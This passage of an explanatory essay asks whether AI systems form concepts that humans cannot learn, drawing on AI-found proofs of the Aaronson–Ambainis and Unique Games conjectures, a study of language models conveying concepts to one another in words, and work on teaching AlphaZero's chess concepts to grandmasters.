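Flipping x₄ always changes f by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping x₃ changes f by 0.1, so its influence is 0.01. Flipping x₁ changes f by 0.2, but only when x₂ is 1, so its influence is 0.04 × ½ = 0.02, and the same goes for x₂. If the conjecture holds, then whenever such a quantity varies enough and combines only a few bits at a time, at least one bit has a substantial influence, however many bits there are. An ordinary computer could then imitate the quantum one by reading the most influential bit, recalculating the influences, and repeating until the answer is nearly certain.

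The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) found the proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture by running a research system on an unreleased Anthropic model. The system had a complete proof by the third day. Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026) then wrote an exposition in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* that organises the proof into four main steps and relates each to existing research.

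The exposition starts from *fractional certificates*. An ordinary certificate is a set of bits that settles the answer whatever the other bits are. For example, if the question is whether a string contains a 1, a single 1 is a certificate. The fractional version gives each bit a weight instead of including it or leaving it out. Shachar Lovett and Jiapeng Zhang used this concept in 2023 and made a related conjecture. Blanc and colleagues compare that conjecture with the inequality in the new proof, and relate another step to a lemma by David Reimer, whose work PSI lists among the proof's sources.

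In a message that PSI published, these experts said that the proof extends several lines of earlier work and brings them together "in a rather magical way". By their account, the AI system mostly extended human concepts and combined them in an unexpected way. This would be surprising if stronger systems had to abandon human concepts, but it is less so for a model that learned mathematics from human papers.

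The experts were unusually well prepared, having proved a special case of the conjecture themselves in August 2026, and they used Anthropic's public models to help with the exposition. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, wrote that he had not yet understood the proof and was no longer an expert on his own conjecture. A few specialists with AI assistance therefore understood the proof before one of the people who posed the problem did.

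### "Some alien craziness"

The mathematician Dana Moshkovitz called part of an AI proof alien. The proof, of the Unique Games Conjecture, was among hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than a standard method of approximation is intractable. Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for much of her career. On the night of the release, she sent her first impressions to her husband, Scott Aaronson, who published them in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026).

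Proofs in this field often use error-correcting codes, which store a message with enough repetition that someone can detect errors by reading a few entries. The long code, a standard one, records the answer to every possible yes-or-no question about the message. A message of three bits has 256 such questions. Moshkovitz wrote that the AI proof used a "completely new bizarre code", which she called "some alien craziness". She said it was built by a recursive procedure and was neither the long code nor the more compact short code.

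This is the best evidence from the 2026 proofs that an AI system has formed a concept unlike those people were using. But inventing a new code is not unusual in itself. According to Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026), Dor Minzer of MIT and two graduate students also constructed a new error-correcting code to prove a weaker, related conjecture, and posted their proof three weeks before OpenAI's release.

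Some of the strangeness came from the writing. Moshkovitz complained of irrelevant citations and unexplained steps, and said nobody could read the paper without AI help. When she asked OpenAI's model Astra for a reasonable statement of what the new code achieves, it assembled one from claims scattered throughout the paper. She also thought there might be a proof using a more natural code. If there is, the theorem does not require the strange code, which reflects the path the AI system happened to take.

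Her message also says "there's a lot for us to learn from the aliens". If people do learn the code, it was never alien in the strict sense. When she wrote, it was too early to tell whether they would. Aaronson reported that apparently nobody had yet understood more than a very few of the proofs.

### Which concepts fit into words

Mathematicians can define their concepts formally, but most everyday concepts have no formal definition. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* measured how well language models can convey 1,270 concepts to one another in words. The concepts came from criteria for judging jokes, stories, news and other texts, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise.

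One model, the transmitter, uses a description of the concept to label a set of texts yes or no. Another, the receiver, gets only the labelled texts and writes a description meant to reproduce the labels. The transmitter then applies both descriptions to new texts. The score is the mutual information between the two new sets of labels, so it is zero if they agree only as often as expected by chance.

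This test doesn't ask the receiver to name the concept, because a model can produce words that sound right without being able to apply them. But a receiver can score well by finding a different rule that fits the labels. A rule that always gives the opposite answer would get a perfect score too, so the researchers also checked how often the labels agreed.

The researchers tried every pairing of 14 models, which had between 1.2 and 73 billion parameters, and searched for the best description of each concept. As a reference, they used simple rules that a computer can check, such as whether a text contains a question mark. They then fitted a curve to each concept's scores to see what happened as the models became more capable:

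| As models became more capable | Concepts | What these concepts tended to involve |
|---|---|---|
| Scores reached the reference | 321 | Local patterns, such as a setup and punchline |
| Scores were still rising | 884 | The structure of a whole text, such as a consistent fictional world |
| Scores levelled off below the reference | 65 | Identity and social groups, such as a community's in-jokes |

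Looser limits made communication easier for most of these concepts. The 884 rising concepts are less certain than they look, because the researchers fitted a straight line to them. Two sets of yes-or-no labels can share at most one bit, so the rise can't continue forever, and some of these concepts may level off below the reference. Individual classifications are also unstable. When the researchers resampled their data, 163 of the 1,270 concepts had less than a 60% chance of staying in the same group.

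Larger models do not seem likely to solve the problem with the 65 concepts in the last row. All of them stayed below the reference even with GPT-5.6, which is far more capable than the 14 models in the main test. Showing the receiver 90 labelled texts instead of 30 didn't help either, and the models labelled these concepts as consistently as the others. The researchers suggest that people learn such concepts by belonging to a community. If so, learning them requires shared experience, which more memory or computation cannot replace.

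People often agree on concepts that the models fail to convey. The researchers found studies of human agreement for 37 of the 65 such concepts, and people agreed moderately or highly on 28 of them. For example, trained annotators largely agree on whom a dark-humour meme targets, with a score of 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. But people agreed poorly on 53% of the 679 concepts that models could convey or were getting better at conveying, including how much laughter a joke gets (0.12).

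These differences are evidence that how much a description can convey depends on who has to use it. The comparison with people is rough, though, because human annotators may agree on a concept they already had, not one they learned from words. All the concepts also came from people, so the results show that models have trouble with some human concepts, but not whether people would have trouble with concepts a model formed itself.

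Examples might convey concepts that words cannot. The grandmasters studied AlphaZero's concepts through puzzles with solutions, without any definitions. But when four labelled examples were added to the transmitter's description, the two models that benefited most gained only about 0.006 bits on average, well below the measurement noise of about 0.05 bits. The difference may arise because a chess player can test a guess by working out what happens next, whereas a label on a joke doesn't explain why it applies.

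### The concepts that nobody tried to teach

Schut and colleagues say their method "finds novel yet teachable concepts". They removed concepts that another AI system could not learn, so the grandmasters never saw the ones most likely to be alien. The grandmasters' success shows that AlphaZero has some concepts that are both new and learnable. This result is informative because the lessons could have failed, but it does not show how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn.

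The discarded directions are hard to interpret. Many probably corresponded to nothing AlphaZero used. Others may have been useful to AlphaZero but too hard for the student system to learn, and a grandmaster might still have learned some of those. Pierucci and colleagues propose finding influential patterns first and describing them later, which would avoid discarding these cases.

Mathematicians select in a similar way, though not on purpose. The Aaronson–Ambainis proof quickly received a clear exposition because it was close to work that a few experts knew well. Proofs with stranger concepts would take longer to explain, so the first AI proofs that people understand will tend to be those with the most familiar concepts. First impressions can be biased the other way, because a badly written proof can look alien even when its ideas are ordinary.

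A fairer test would draw concepts at random from those shown to affect a system's play, without first checking whether anyone can learn them. Researchers would put the same effort into teaching each one. If people learned all 30 concepts in such a sample, probably no more than about a tenth of the system's concepts would be beyond them, because if a tenth were unlearnable, a random sample of 30 would include none of them only 4% of the time. If people failed to learn a concept, researchers would need to try again with a different teacher or a better explanation before calling it alien.
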